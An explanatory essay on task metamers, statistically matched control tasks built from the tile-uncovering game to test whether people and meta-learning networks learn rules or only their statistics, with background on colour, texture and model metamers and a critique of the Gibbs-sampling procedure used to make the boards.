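# Task metamers as a test of inductive bias in people and machines

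## What problem are task metamers meant to solve?

A task metamer is a control task for experiments that compare how people and machines learn. The experimenter starts with a set of tasks that follow a rule, builds a second set with nearly the same measurable statistics but without using the rule, and compares how well people and machines do on each set. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced the approach with a game of uncovering coloured tiles on a grid. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) later introduced the name.

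A learner can score well on new examples of a rule-governed task without having learned the rule, which is the problem task metamers are meant to solve. The rule creates regularities in the examples it produces, and learning those regularities is often enough to get the answers right.

### One score, two possible rules

Two different rules can turn the English statement "The zebra does chuckle" into the question "Does the zebra chuckle?" One moves the main verb's auxiliary (here "does") to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results only for sentences such as "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

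McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained small neural networks on questions for which both rules give the same answer. Some were LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. On new sentences of the familiar kind, the typical LSTM got 94 to 100 per cent of its outputs exactly right, depending on the variant. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, it began the question with the main verb's auxiliary only 1 to 5 per cent of the time. It had settled on the first-auxiliary rule, which nobody could have known from its score on the familiar kind of sentence.

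That score could even be misleading. A GRU, a close relative of the LSTM, got 77 per cent of ordinary outputs right, while an LSTM with the same mechanism for looking back at the input got 98 per cent. But the GRU chose the main verb's auxiliary 78 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the LSTM.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can show the same gap more starkly. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers from 50 random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights. Every model scored 100 per cent on ordinary test items. On the sentences that separate the rules, every run that stabilised scored either 100 per cent or 0. With some mixtures of training data, runs that differed only in their seed produced both outcomes.

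The same problem arises outside grammar. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million solar systems simulated with Newton's laws. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fit its outputs. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of the formulas was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one body's mass and did not depend on distance.

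In both cases the experimenters could expose the gap because they knew what to look for. McCoy and colleagues could write down the rival rule, and Vafa and colleagues knew which physical quantities a Newtonian would use. But many rules leave behind a mix of regularities that nobody has listed, so experimenters have no rival rule from which to write test items. Task metamers are meant for these cases.

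### Inductive bias

If two generalisations fit the same data equally well, the data cannot explain why a learner prefers one of them. Whatever does explain the preference is the learner's inductive bias. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with a learner who is shown a blue triangle and told that it is a "blick", an invented word. Generalising by shape and generalising by colour both fit this example, but a learner who generalises by shape will call a red triangle a blick and not a blue square, while one who generalises by colour will do the reverse.

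Every learner needs some inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues support this with the no-free-lunch theorem, by which, roughly, no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function could have produced the data. An algorithm that learns a problem from few examples does so because its bias suits that problem.

A neural network's bias can come from its architecture, its starting weights, or the way the trainer sets up the problem. The training objective matters. In the experiments of *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), only transformers trained to predict the next word consistently generalised by grammatical structure across five tasks. The amount of context matters too. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) returned to the planetary orbits and gave a transformer positions as continuous numbers, with some noise added in training. When its context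 covered a long stretch of the orbit, the transformer fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When its context held only the most recent positions, it came to represent forces. So Vafa and colleagues' result shows that accurate prediction did not require Newton's law, not that transformers are unable to find it.

The amount of data a learner needs also reflects its inductive bias. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human learner receives roughly 10 to 100 million words of language, whereas large language models train on trillions. They take the difference as evidence that the models lack human-like inductive biases.

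### Meta-learning, and what researchers hoped for from it

A trainer can correct an unsuitable bias by building the missing knowledge into the learner by hand. Another way is meta-learning, in which the trainer gives the learner many related tasks so that it learns new tasks of the same family quickly. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) describes a common version. The trainer copies the network, trains the copy on some examples of one task, and tests it on further examples of that task. The trainer then uses the copy's errors to change the original slightly, so that a fresh copy would learn the task better. After many rounds with different tasks, the original has starting weights that let it learn a new task of the same family with little training.

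Let θ be the starting weights and α the size of a training step. After one step on a task, the copy has weights θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ), where L_train is its error on the training examples. The trainer looks for the θ that minimizes L_test(θ′), the copy's error on the further examples, averaged over all the tasks.

In another version, the weights stay fixed after meta-training, and the network adapts to a new task only through its internal activity as examples or rewards come in. The main agents in the tile studies (agents are artificial learners that play the game) work this way. They are LSTMs that receive their previous action and its reward along with each new view of the grid.

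The choice of tasks influences a learner's bias. Griffiths and colleagues describe a network that trains on a series of small category-learning problems in which shape always determines which items belong to a category. The network should develop a bias towards shape, or towards colour if the trainer changes the labels so that colour determines membership.

Meta-learning a network's starting weights can greatly reduce the data and training it needs. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a network with meta-learned starting weights picked up a new linguistic rule from 100 examples, while the same architecture otherwise needed about 20,000. In the paper's own experiments, four architectures had to learn a logical concept from five labelled pictures. They reached 64 to 72 per cent accuracy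 after 200 training steps from random starting weights, and 82 to 86 per cent after one step from meta-learned weights.

Training on families of related tasks appealed to researchers who wanted networks with abstract knowledge, because nobody had to spell that knowledge out. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) sets out the view that the researcher only has to define the learning problems, and optimisation will find whatever inductive biases help to solve them. If one rule generates every task in a family, knowing that rule helps a lot with each new task, so training should favour learning it.

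Early results gave this some support. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) reviews networks that adapted quickly to new languages, and others that combined familiar parts in new ways. The strongest evidence probably comes from Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They gave people 14 worked examples in an invented language and asked them to carry out ten new instructions. People gave the answer that the grammar requires 80.7 per cent of the time. A standard transformer, after practice on a stream of similar tasks with other grammars, did so 82.4 per cent of the time. The figures are close partly because Lake and Baroni mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the human rate. But the transformer's best answers were all correct, so it was able to apply the new grammar.

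But the tasks in such a family also share every regularity that the rule produces, and a network that learns those regularities will improve on new tasks too. Meta-learning is itself a kind of learning, so the question of which generalisation the learner prefers applies to it as well. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues called this preference a "meta-inductive bias". Results from Bencomo and colleagues give a reason to take it seriously. They trained an LSTM on arithmetic with odd moduli (clock arithmetic with an odd number of hours). Given 20 examples as images, it had a mean squared error of 0.12 on moduli from its training range and 0.87 on even ones, so it had not learned modular arithmetic in general.

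### The tile game

Kumar and colleagues needed a task that people could play without being taught any rule and that a network could practise millions of times. Their game starts with a 7 by 7 grid of tiles, with one showing red and the other 48 covered. Clicking a covered tile reveals whether it is red or blue. The player tries to uncover every red tile while uncovering as few blue ones as possible, and the game ends when the last red tile is uncovered.

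Agents earn 1 point for a red tile and 10 for the last one. They lose 1 for a blue tile and 2 for clicking a tile that is already uncovered. People saw a similar score on the screen, though it earned them no money. Their incentive was to save time, because the next grid appeared only once they had found all the red tiles.

Each board is a grid with a fixed arrangement of red tiles, and it counts as one task because the arrangement determines which clicks earn points and which lose them. A click in the top left corner may be right on one board and wrong on the next, so the player has to work out each board afresh from the tiles uncovered so far. The player can still carry over knowledge of how red tiles are usually arranged. A set of boards made by one rule is therefore a family of related tasks, as meta-learning requires.

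Suppose that the red tiles always fill a rectangle. A player who knows this and has found red tiles at row 2, column 3 and at row 4, column 6 can uncover the other ten tiles of the block between them without any risk. Another player has never thought of rectangles, but has noticed over many boards that a covered tile with red on two sides always turns out red, and that a blue tile beside a red one tends to have more blue in line with it. This player will also uncover few blue tiles. The two players could score about the same on new boards, although only one of them uses the rectangle rule.

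Kumar and colleagues hypothesized in 2023 that networks that meta-learn on rule-generated boards may pick up the statistics of those boards without encoding the rule, whereas people look for the rule. They assume that a rule is simpler than a description of the statistics it produces. The rectangle fits that assumption because four numbers (top, bottom, left and right edge) specify the whole board, and only 784 of the roughly 563 trillion possible colourings of the grid are filled rectangles.

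### Scoring a player against a simple strategy

A raw count of blue tiles is hard to compare across boards, since boards differ in how many red tiles they have and in how scattered these are. Kumar and colleagues therefore also measure players against a simple strategy, which clicks at random on covered tiles next to known red ones. They run it 1,000 times on each board and record the average number of blue tiles and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies from run to run. The neighbour-relative score is

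(blue tiles the player uncovered − the strategy's average) ÷ the strategy's standard deviation.

If the simple strategy of clicking at random next to red tiles uncovers an average of 10 blue tiles, with a standard deviation of 2, a player who uncovers 6 scores (6 − 10) ÷ 2 = −2. Lower is better, and 0 means the player matched the strategy's average. On an easier board, where the strategy averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the same 6 blue tiles give a score of +1, which is worse than the strategy's average.

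The strategy already exploits the fact that red tiles tend to touch. A clearly negative score is therefore a sign that the player is using something more, which may or may not be a rule.

### What people contribute

"Human judgement" in these studies means people's choices of which tile to click next in the game, given what they can see. The agents trained for a million games or more, but people had no practice boards because the experimenters assumed that people bring useful biases from ordinary life.

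In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) also asked people what colour the one hidden tile in a 4 by 4 grid should be if "a very simple rule" had produced the board. They passed these guesses from one person to the next to create the boards on which other people and agents then played.

### The metamer as a control

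The word "metamer" comes from colour vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical. Similarly, a task metamer shares many of the measurable statistics of a rule-generated task but comes from a different process. In the tile game, the metamer boards come from a network that learned to fill in hidden tiles on rule-generated boards. Some metamer boards may happen to obey the rule, but nothing in the process applies it.

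A player who relies on the rule should do worse on metamer boards, where the rule no longer determines which tiles are red. A player who relies on the shared statistics should do about as well on either set. If people do better on the rule-generated boards and an agent does at least as well on the metamer boards, the test is meant to show that people and the agent probably learned different things from similar data.

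## How do task metamers differ from metamers in perception research?

In perception research, two stimuli are metamers if they differ physically but an observer cannot tell them apart. Kumar and colleagues borrowed the word for their matched tasks, but their requirement is looser because a person or machine may still be able to tell the two sets of tasks apart.

### Colour

A full description of a light lists its power at every wavelength, but the eye reduces the light to three numbers. Most people have three types of cone, the receptor cells for colour, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. Each type adds up the light that reaches it, giving more weight to some wavelengths than to others, and passes on only the total. Two lights that produce the same three totals therefore look the same.

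Some invented round figures show how this can happen. Suppose that one unit of yellow light adds 5 to the response of the long-wavelength cones and 4 to that of the medium-wavelength cones. A unit of green adds 4 and 5, a unit of red adds 2 and 1, and the short-wavelength cones do not respond to any of these lights. Twenty units of yellow then give responses of 100 and 80. A mixture of 10 units of green and 30 of red gives

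long: 10 × 4 + 30 × 2 = 100

medium: 10 × 5 + 30 × 1 = 80

A mixture of red and green light can look the same as yellow light, even though it contains no yellow light. Later stages of the visual system cannot recover the difference, because the cones respond to both in the same way.

The match holds only for an observer with these cones. If a unit of green adds 4 instead of 5 to someone's medium-wavelength response, the mixture produces a response of 70 while the yellow light still produces 80, so the two no longer match for that person.

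*MAME* (2025), a study that searches for metamers using people's feedback, recounts that matches like these were the evidence that people do not sense wavelength directly.

### Texture

In 1962 the vision scientist Bela Julesz began to ask whether something similar holds for visual textures. People see at once that some pairs of textures differ, but they have to look closely to tell other pairs apart. A decade later Julesz and co-workers proposed what became known as the Julesz conjecture, that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if the textures have the same first-order and second-order statistics.

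Yellott (1993), in *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture*, explains these statistics by imagining shapes thrown at random onto a black and white image. The first-order statistic is the probability that a single point lands on black. A second-order statistic is the probability that both ends of a line segment land on black, and there is one such statistic for every length and direction of the segment. Triangles give the third-order statistics in the same way. For an image with C columns and R rows, where p is 1 for a black pixel and 0 for a white one, the second-order statistic for a step of n columns and m rows is

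s₂(n, m) = (1 / CR) × Σ p(c, r) × p(c + n, r + m)

The sum runs over all the pixels, and anything beyond the edge counts as white.

If the conjecture had held, textures that matched in these statistics would have looked alike, just as lights that produce the same three cone responses look the same colour. The conjecture survived many tests in the 1970s, but *Visual discrimination of textures with identical third-order statistics* (Julesz, Gilbert and Victor, 1978) reported textures that people can tell apart without effort even though they match in their third-order statistics.

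The best-known examples are the "even" and "odd" textures. To make either one, the experimenter tosses a coin to colour each square in the first row and first column of a grid black or white. The remaining squares follow a rule. Every two-by-two block must contain an even number of black squares in the even texture and an odd number in the odd texture. If three squares of a block are black, white and black, the fourth must be white in the even texture and black in the odd one. In both textures, the chance that any three given squares are all black is one in eight, the same as if every square were coloured by a coin toss, so the rule can be detected only by looking at squares in groups of four.

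People can also tell either texture from a grid coloured entirely by coin tosses. This comparison is probably the closest precursor to the tile experiments, because it compares images made by an explicit rule with images that share many of their statistics but not the rule. Yet people can see the difference without knowing the rule. Julesz and colleagues attributed the difference to local "granularity", a visible consequence of the rule. So when people respond differently to two statistically similar sets of images, they may be using the rule or a statistic that the experimenter did not match.

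Yellott proved that two finite images with identical third-order statistics must be the same image, apart from its position. The even and odd textures therefore have the same third-order statistics only on average, over many images made by each process, and single samples of 50 by 50 squares differ considerably. These differences don't seem to explain how people tell textures apart either. As samples of the odd and coin-toss textures get larger, their third-order statistics become more alike, but people find them easier to tell apart. Yellott also showed how to build pairs of images that have exactly equal second-order statistics but still look different at a glance, so the original conjecture fails even for single images.

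Victor, Conte and Chubb (2017), in *Textures as Probes of Visual Processing*, avoid the difficulty by defining a texture as a collection of images together with a way of drawing samples from it. An average across one very large sample must equal the average across the collection. Task metamers also need to be understood as collections, because Kumar and colleagues compare averages over sets of boards. A single metamer board therefore need not resemble any particular rule-generated board.

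The conjecture's failure showed that people notice some higher-order statistics and miss large classes of others. Victor and colleagues cite recordings in which the visual cortex responds selectively to the ones people notice. Researchers still use matched textures to compare people with machines. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) made textures with three algorithms that each copy different statistics of a source photograph. They showed 51 people three images for a fifth of a second and asked which was the odd one out. The internal representations of three vision transformers predicted people's performance better than those of VGG-19, an older convolutional network that builds its representation of an image from small neighbouring patches. The comparison included only one convolutional network, so it is hard to say how much of the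 difference is due to the architecture.

### Model metamers

One of those three algorithms matches statistics of the activity inside a neural network. A model metamer reproduces the activity itself at one chosen stage of the network. Jenelle Feather, Josh McDermott and colleagues introduced model metamers in a 2019 conference paper, which Kumar and colleagues cite as a related idea. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues published a larger study in 2023, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

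They begin with a natural image, say of a dog, and record the activity A that it produces at one stage of a trained network. They then feed the network random noise, record the activity A′ at the same stage, and change the pixels a little so as to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

which is the size of the mismatch relative to the original activity. They repeat this for 24,000 steps and never alter the network itself. Each stage of these networks receives its input only from earlier stages, so once the activity matches at one stage it matches at all later ones, including the final decision.

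The match is never perfect, so an image had to meet two conditions to be used. The activity it produced in the network had to be closer to the original's than chance would allow, judged against a million random pairs of training images, and the network had to put both images in the same category.

Feather and colleagues then asked whether people could recognise the metamers. A participant saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and chose one of 16 pictured categories such as dog, chair or truck. Guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. For all ten standard vision networks, people recognised fewer of the metamers made from later stages, and did little better than guess on those from the last stages. Many of these images look like noise, but the networks classified them as well as they classified the natural images.

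Networks trained without category labels gave similar results, and so did two speech networks when people had to pick the word they heard from 793 options. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small changes designed to fool it, made the metamers easier for people to recognise. But late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images for every network.

When Feather and colleagues gave late-stage metamers from one standard network to other networks, those networks also mostly failed to recognise them. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network rather than necessary for recognising objects. People might have such peculiarities too, but nobody can make the equivalent stimuli for a person,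 because that would take full access to the brain's activity. Feather and colleagues doubt that the peculiarities are unavoidable, since changes to training and architecture reduced them.

Feather and colleagues already use "metamer" differently from colour scientists. They asked only whether people would put a metamer and the original image in the same category. People could often tell the two apart easily. Feather and colleagues thought it too strict to require that they couldn't, because a person can notice any difference at all, while most of these networks learn a single task. But the network itself still treats the two images as the same from the matched stage onwards.

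### Newer networks and a return to human judgement

Later studies have extended the method to newer architectures, and *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to networks that take graphs instead of images as input. For vision, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, confirmed that late-stage metamers of single networks, including a vision transformer, are unrecognisable. They then optimised one image to match several networks at once. The late-stage images became recognisable with four convolutional networks, which fits the idea that peculiarities of single networks make metamers unrecognisable, but not with four standard transformers. They measured recognition with other networks, so their scores are only indirect evidence about people.

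In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) tested how far a match made for one kind of network holds for another. They fitted each of 80 pretrained vision networks, from 15 families, to predict brain responses in eight people. For each family they made images that leave its predictions almost unchanged, and then gave these images to the other families. On their scale, 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated images. The average error was 0.09 within the family that an image was made for and 0.41 in the others. The matches therefore carried over in part, and they could carry over better from one family to another than in reverse.

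Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, went back to letting people's judgements define the match. Their 45 participants looked at between one and ten places in a photograph, then waited five seconds while an image generator built a new scene from a blurred version of the photograph and the details at those places. Participants then saw either the original or the new scene for a fifth of a second and said whether it was the same as the first. They accepted 29.4 per cent of the generated scenes as the same, and Raina and colleagues count only those as metamers. Another ten people accepted 54.5 per cent of the same kind of scene when these were mixed with cruder versions. People's judgements of sameness may therefore depend on the comparison images as well as on what they remember.

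### Does the borrowed name mislead?

| | What matches | Who or what treats the two as the same | What a difference in response shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour metamers | The responses of three types of cone | A person with those cones | This observer's cones differ from the ones the match was made for |
| Matched textures | Low-order statistics, on average | People at a glance, if the Julesz conjecture were true | People use something beyond those statistics |
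| Model metamers | Activity at one stage of a network | The network, from that stage onwards | People rely on information that the network discards |
| Task metamers | Many statistics of two sets of boards | Nobody has to | The player uses something that differs between the sets, possibly the rule |

Task metamers resemble colour metamers in that two different ways of making boards can produce much the same statistics, just as two different spectra can produce the same cone responses. But cone responses occur in the observer's eye, whereas the experimenter chooses which statistics of the boards to compare.

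The experiment works only if some player responds differently to the rule-generated boards and the metamer boards. If the two sets were metamers for people in the sense used in perception research, people would play both equally well. Kumar and colleagues train separate agents on each set, so no agent has the chance to confuse them.

Task metamers can fairly be described as metamers for a hypothetical player who uses only the shared statistics, but the experiment is meant to find out whether the agents are such players. The closest thing to a real observer is the masked-prediction network, which generates the metamer boards by sampling from what it has learned about the rule-generated ones. Even if the two sets of boards were equivalent for that network, they might not be for an agent with a different architecture and task. The results of Feather and colleagues and of Ono and colleagues give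 good reason to expect that such matches will often fail to carry over from one system to another.

The name "metamer" is most likely to mislead people about how complete the match is. Two lights that are colour metamers produce the same response in the cones, so no later stage of vision can tell them apart. A player of the tile game sees the tiles and can use any regularity in them, including those that nobody compared. The even and odd textures show why a difference in performance could come from such a regularity rather than from the rule. A reader who takes "metamer" literally may wrongly conclude that only the rule can explain the difference.

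"Statistically matched control tasks" would be a more accurate name. In their first study with the tile game, Kumar and colleagues called the matched tasks "null" tasks, which at least identified them as controls. To justify "metamer" in the older sense, an experimenter could train a network to tell which of the two sets a board came from. If the network did no better than chance on new boards, the sets would be metamers for that network.

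## How is a set of task metamers made?

Kumar and colleagues make a metamer board by starting from a random board and recolouring it one tile at a time, using the predictions of the network trained on rule-generated boards.

### The procedure

The 2023 study repeats these steps for each of its eight rules.

1. Generate boards from the rule. For the copy rule, Kumar and colleagues colour a 3 by 3 block at random, place it somewhere on the 7 by 7 grid, and place an identical block where the two do not overlap.
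2. Train a masked-prediction network on these boards. It has three fully connected layers of 49 units. Each training example is a board with one random tile hidden, and the network outputs a probability of red for every tile.
3. Colour a new grid by tossing a fair coin for each of the 49 tiles.
4. Hide one tile, read off the network's probability that it is red given the other 48, and colour it red with that probability. Do the same for every other tile, in random order. These 49 updates make one sweep.
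5. Complete 20 sweeps (980 updates) and keep only the final board. Return to step 3 for the next board.

The training in step 2 reduces the cross-entropy, which penalises the network for giving the true colour a low probability. If y is 1 for a red tile and 0 for a blue one, and q is the network's probability of red, the loss for that tile is

−[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

The loss is about 0.05 if the network gives the true colour a probability of 0.95, and about 3 if that probability is 0.05. Training ran for 4,000 passes, or stopped early once accuracy averaged at least 99 per cent over five passes. The networks typically reached 95 to 99 per cent accuracy. In their first study, Kumar and colleagues trained a single network on every board their grammar can produce, and it reached about 99 per cent.

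These figures may overstate how well the networks predict the hidden tile. Each network outputs the whole board, including the 48 tiles it can see. If the accuracy counts all 49 tiles, a network that copied the visible ones and guessed the hidden one at random would score about 99 per cent.

Steps 3 to 5 are a form of Gibbs sampling, which needs only the conditional distribution of one tile at a time. This suits the problem because there are far too many possible boards to list with their probabilities.

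### A board with two tiles

Suppose a board has only two tiles and the rule is that they match. The legal boards are red–red and blue–blue, and a perfect network always gives the hidden tile the colour of the visible one.

If the coin tosses produce red–blue and the first tile is resampled, the network makes it blue. The board is now blue–blue, and no later update will change it. Every other starting board also settles on a legal board. A perfect network therefore produces only boards that obey the rule, so it makes no metamers.

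Even with perfect predictions, the procedure can get the proportions of boards wrong. Suppose that 90 per cent of the rule-generated boards are red–red. The predictions are the same as before, because a red tile still always goes with another red tile, so starting from coin tosses still produces red–red only half the time. Kumar and colleagues' claim that the conditional distributions contain "all the relevant statistical information about the boards" holds if every possible board has some chance of occurring, but a strict rule excludes most boards.

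An imperfect network behaves differently. If it gives the matching colour a probability of 0.95, each newly resampled tile matches the other 95 per cent of the time, whatever the board looked like before. So 5 per cent of the finished boards break the rule. The copy rule requires nine pairs of tiles to match. If the network makes independent errors on these pairs, the share of boards with at least one mismatch is

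1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37

At a probability of 0.99, the share falls to about 9 per cent. This calculation is simplified, because a real network must also locate the two blocks and may add red tiles outside them.

The 0.95 is the probability that the network gives to the right colour, not its accuracy. If accuracy means how often the more probable colour is correct, a network that always gave the right colour a probability of 0.6 would be 100 per cent accurate, but sampling from it would produce the wrong colour 40 per cent of the time.

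### Boards the network has never seen

With two tiles, training covers every possible colour of the visible tile, but on a 7 by 7 grid it covers almost none of the possible arrangements of the 48 visible tiles. The rectangle rule, for example, allows only 784 boards, so after the coin tosses the chance that the visible tiles fit any rectangle is less than one in 300 billion. When they fit none, neither the rule nor the training boards determine the hidden tile's colour, and the probability the network outputs depends on how it extrapolates.

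At least the first sweeps therefore reflect the network's own inductive bias. Kumar and colleagues accept this and describe Gibbs sampling as a convenient way to sample from "the biases that the network has learned". This leaves open whether boards made by one network are easier for other networks.

Perfect predictions would also leave the sampler stuck on 441 of the 784 rectangles, those at least two tiles wide and two tiles high. Turning a 2 by 3 rectangle into a 2 by 4 one, for example, means changing two tiles, and the board is illegal after only one of those changes. The sampler could still lengthen a single row of three red tiles, because the next tile past either end could be red or blue without breaking the rule (unless the row touches the edge of the grid). Metamers come from the network's errors on boards like those in its training set, and from its guesses about boards unlike them.

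### Are 20 sweeps enough?

If a Gibbs sampler runs long enough, the boards it produces usually settle into a stationary distribution, which further updates leave unchanged. From then on, the starting board no longer matters. The number of updates needed to reach this distribution is called the mixing time.

Kumar and colleagues justify 20 sweeps by citing a 1990 result by Persi Diaconis and co-workers that the mixing time of a random walk on a hypercube is of the order of (1/4) n log n steps. They put this at around 20 steps for n = 49, which is roughly what a base-10 logarithm gives. Such results usually use the natural logarithm, which gives about 48. The 20 sweeps make 980 updates, many times more than either figure.

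The hypercube walk is a much easier case than the metamer sampler. Each corner of a 49-dimensional hypercube corresponds to one colouring of the grid, and a step along an edge changes one tile. The walk picks its steps without regard to the colours of the other tiles, and in the long run it visits every board equally often, so the time it needs can be worked out from the number of tiles alone. The metamer sampler's steps depend on the network's predictions, which can keep a board unchanged for a long time.

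The two-tile board shows how much this matters. Start from red–red and resample the two tiles in turn for 20 sweeps, or 40 updates. If the network gives the matching colour a probability of p, the chance that the last tile resampled is red is

½ × [1 + (2p − 1)⁴⁰]

For p = 0.95 this is 51 per cent, so the start hardly matters any more. For p = 0.99 it is 72 per cent, and for p = 0.999 it is 96 per cent. All three cases use the same number of tiles and updates, but the better the network predicts, the more updates the sampler needs before its starting point stops affecting the result.

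Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, prove a bound that takes such dependence into account. They study the same kind of sampler applied to text, with positions resampled at random. For each position, they add up the most that changing any other single position could shift its predicted probabilities. Let α be the largest of these totals. If α is below 1, the sampler comes within a distance ε of its stationary distribution after at most

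n / (1 − α) × (log n + log 1/ε)

updates. For 49 tiles and the common threshold of ε = 1/4, this guarantees that 980 updates are enough only if α is below about 0.74. The two-tile network with p = 0.95 already has an α of 0.9, because changing the visible tile moves the probability of red from 0.95 to 0.05. With a rule like the rectangle, many tiles bear on the hidden one, so α could easily exceed 1, and then the bound guarantees nothing.

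Sana and colleagues also prove that mixing can be very slow if leaving some group of states always requires an improbable choice. For the tile game, this implies that a network would need at least 1,250 updates if it gave a probability of 0.9999 to the existing colour of every tile on the legal boards.

None of this proves that 20 sweeps were too few, because the guarantee is conservative. For BERT, a widely used masked language model, it applies only if the experimenter flattens the predictions far more than fast mixing requires in practice. But Sana and colleagues did find traps when they left BERT's predictions unchanged. They counted 17 in 30 runs of 10,000 updates. The traps lasted 671 updates on average, and the longest, a row of 15 full stops, lasted 4,950.

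Griffiths, who co-wrote the metamer studies, had encountered the same problem in work on language. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) point out that a sampler that reaches "Papua New Guinea" is unlikely to change any one of the three words while the other two are in place. The 2 by 3 rectangle is stuck for the same reason. Some of their runs repeated one sentence for 5,000 rounds of updates. They added a small chance of restarting from a blank sentence and discarded the first 1,000 rounds after each start, far more than necessary under the n log n estimate they cite.

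These numbers do not apply to the tile game, because a tile can take only two values and a word can take thousands. Kumar and colleagues also begin every board from fresh coin tosses, so one trapped run affects only one board. Still, an estimate based on the number of tiles should be checked. A simple check would be to start some runs from rule-generated boards and others from coin tosses, and see whether the two groups have the same statistics after 20 sweeps.

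### Do the network's predictions fit together?

The network may not encode a single distribution over all the tiles, because it learns to predict each tile from the others and its training doesn't force those predictions to agree with one another. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless describe the sampler's stationary distribution as the one the network encodes.

In *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization*, Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2013) call a collection of conditional distributions like this a dependency network. They warn that learning the distributions separately will probably make them inconsistent, meaning that no single distribution over whole boards has all of them as its conditionals.

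This is because there are more predictions to fit than free probabilities. By the formulas in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023), a distribution over all colourings of 49 tiles has 2⁴⁹ − 1 free probabilities. There are 49 × 2⁴⁸ predictions for one hidden tile at a time, about 24 times as many. Even with two tiles, there are four predictions and only three free probabilities.

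Suppose that the two-tile network gives the matching colour a probability of 0.95 when the first tile is hidden, but 0.99 when the second is. Write R₁ for "the first tile is red", B₂ for "the second tile is blue", and so on. Any genuine distribution must satisfy

[P(R₁|R₂) / P(B₁|R₂)] × [P(B₁|B₂) / P(R₁|B₂)] = [P(R₂|R₁) / P(B₂|R₁)] × [P(B₂|B₁) / P(R₂|B₁)]

The left side is 19 × 19 = 361 and the right side is 99 × 99 = 9,801, so no distribution fits.

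The sampler still produces boards, but how often they break the rule depends on the order of the updates. When it always resamples the first tile last, 5 per cent of the boards break the rule, compared with 1 per cent when it always resamples the second tile last. With a random order, as in the tile studies, the average is 3 per cent. The tiles then match 97 per cent of the time, which agrees with neither of the network's predictions. *Closed-Form Learning of Markov Networks from Dependency Networks* (2012) warns of both effects.

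Masked language models routinely fail this kind of test. Sana and colleagues ran it 300 times on each of five models, and the two sides typically differed by a factor of about two. GPT-2, which predicts text from left to right, passes automatically because its predictions always define a single distribution. Nobody seems to have published the same test for the tile networks, though it would be easy to run.

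Researchers disagree about how much harm inconsistency does. Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling*, warn that Gibbs sampling may amplify the errors. Yamakoshi and colleagues argue that choosing positions at random gives one definite distribution, and that inconsistencies tend to be negligible with plenty of training data. In their samples from BERT, words' frequency ranks had a correlation of 0.75 with their ranks in BERT's training text.

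Takabatake and Akaho (2026), in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*, put a limit on the damage. Let p be the distribution of the rule-generated boards and π the stationary distribution of a sampler that picks tiles at random. They prove that

average over tiles of D(p's conditional, π's conditional) ≤ average over tiles of D(p's conditional, the network's prediction)

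where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. So if the network predicts well on rule-generated boards, the sampler's conditional distributions must be close to the rule's. In tests with 12 two-valued variables, the left side came close to the limit.

But the bound compares only conditional distributions, which do not determine how often each board occurs. If the rule produces red–red 90 per cent of the time and a sampler does so 50 per cent of the time, the left side of the bound can still be zero. Takabatake and Akaho also prove that π approaches p as the training data grow, but only if every possible board has some chance of occurring under p, which is not true of the tile rules.

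The metamer boards therefore depend on both the network and the procedure for sampling from it, including the order of updates and perhaps the number of sweeps. *DUEL* (2026) makes a similar point about masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words a few at a time. The same trained network gives a different distribution for each policy of choosing which words to fill in next. The boards can still be good controls, because they only have to resemble the rule-generated boards in the respects that matter. But the network's accuracy does not guarantee that resemblance, so the experimenter has to measure it on the finished boards.

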